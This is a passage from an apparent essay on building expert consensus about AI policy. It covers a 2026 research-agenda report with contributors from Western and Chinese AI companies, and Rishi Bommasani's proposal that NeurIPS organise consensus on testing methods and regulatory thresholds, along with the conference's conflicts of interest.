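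They found agreement partly by looking for subjects on which rivals could cooperate without losing anything. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about safety, since a crash is bad for both. The 2026 contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. By contrast, no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have made no commitments, but few other documents on AI risk have contributors from both Chinese and Western companies.

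Contributors to the 2026 edition, published in July, describe it as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report and "not a policy document", but they come closer to policy than the first group did. A new section for policymakers sorts the research priorities by subjects such as cyberattacks, child safety and open-weight models. The priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Scientists can study both measures, but they won't do much good until someone requires them.

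On child safety, the contributors say the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They also say that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". So although the group set out to recommend only research, it concluded that a lack of research was often not the problem. It kept its contributors despite this conclusion, perhaps because it did not specify what the incentives should be or who should enforce them.

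### Asking a conference for a consensus

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, argues that many people produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but nobody organises researchers to reach agreement on the questions policymakers need answered. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, take on the job.

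He suggests starting with small trials. The conference could set up a working group that meets all year, invite papers that try to settle a dispute, or hold debates and survey the audience before and after. He would begin with technical questions that existing laws depend on. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires companies to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have never agreed on what those methods are. He would avoid broad political questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

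Bommasani would have experts state which tests measure what they are meant to measure and how much each costs to run. Politicians would still decide how much cost to impose on developers. This division of work is sensible, and the experts' assessments would supply much of what a map of pre-release testing lacks. His other example is the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. Researchers disagree about these thresholds in published work, but California's legislators still had to choose one.

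He takes the IPCC as his model but describes its approval process more favourably than Stavins would, writing that scientists can veto any change that misrepresents their consensus. He acknowledges that seeking consensus can play down extreme risks, but publishing the survey results would help with that.

The harder problem is that many people at NeurIPS work for AI companies, and the conference depends on those companies for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest as it does when reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else. A consensus on which tests regulators should trust would need the people who know the most powerful models best, and most of them work for the companies that would have to pass those tests.
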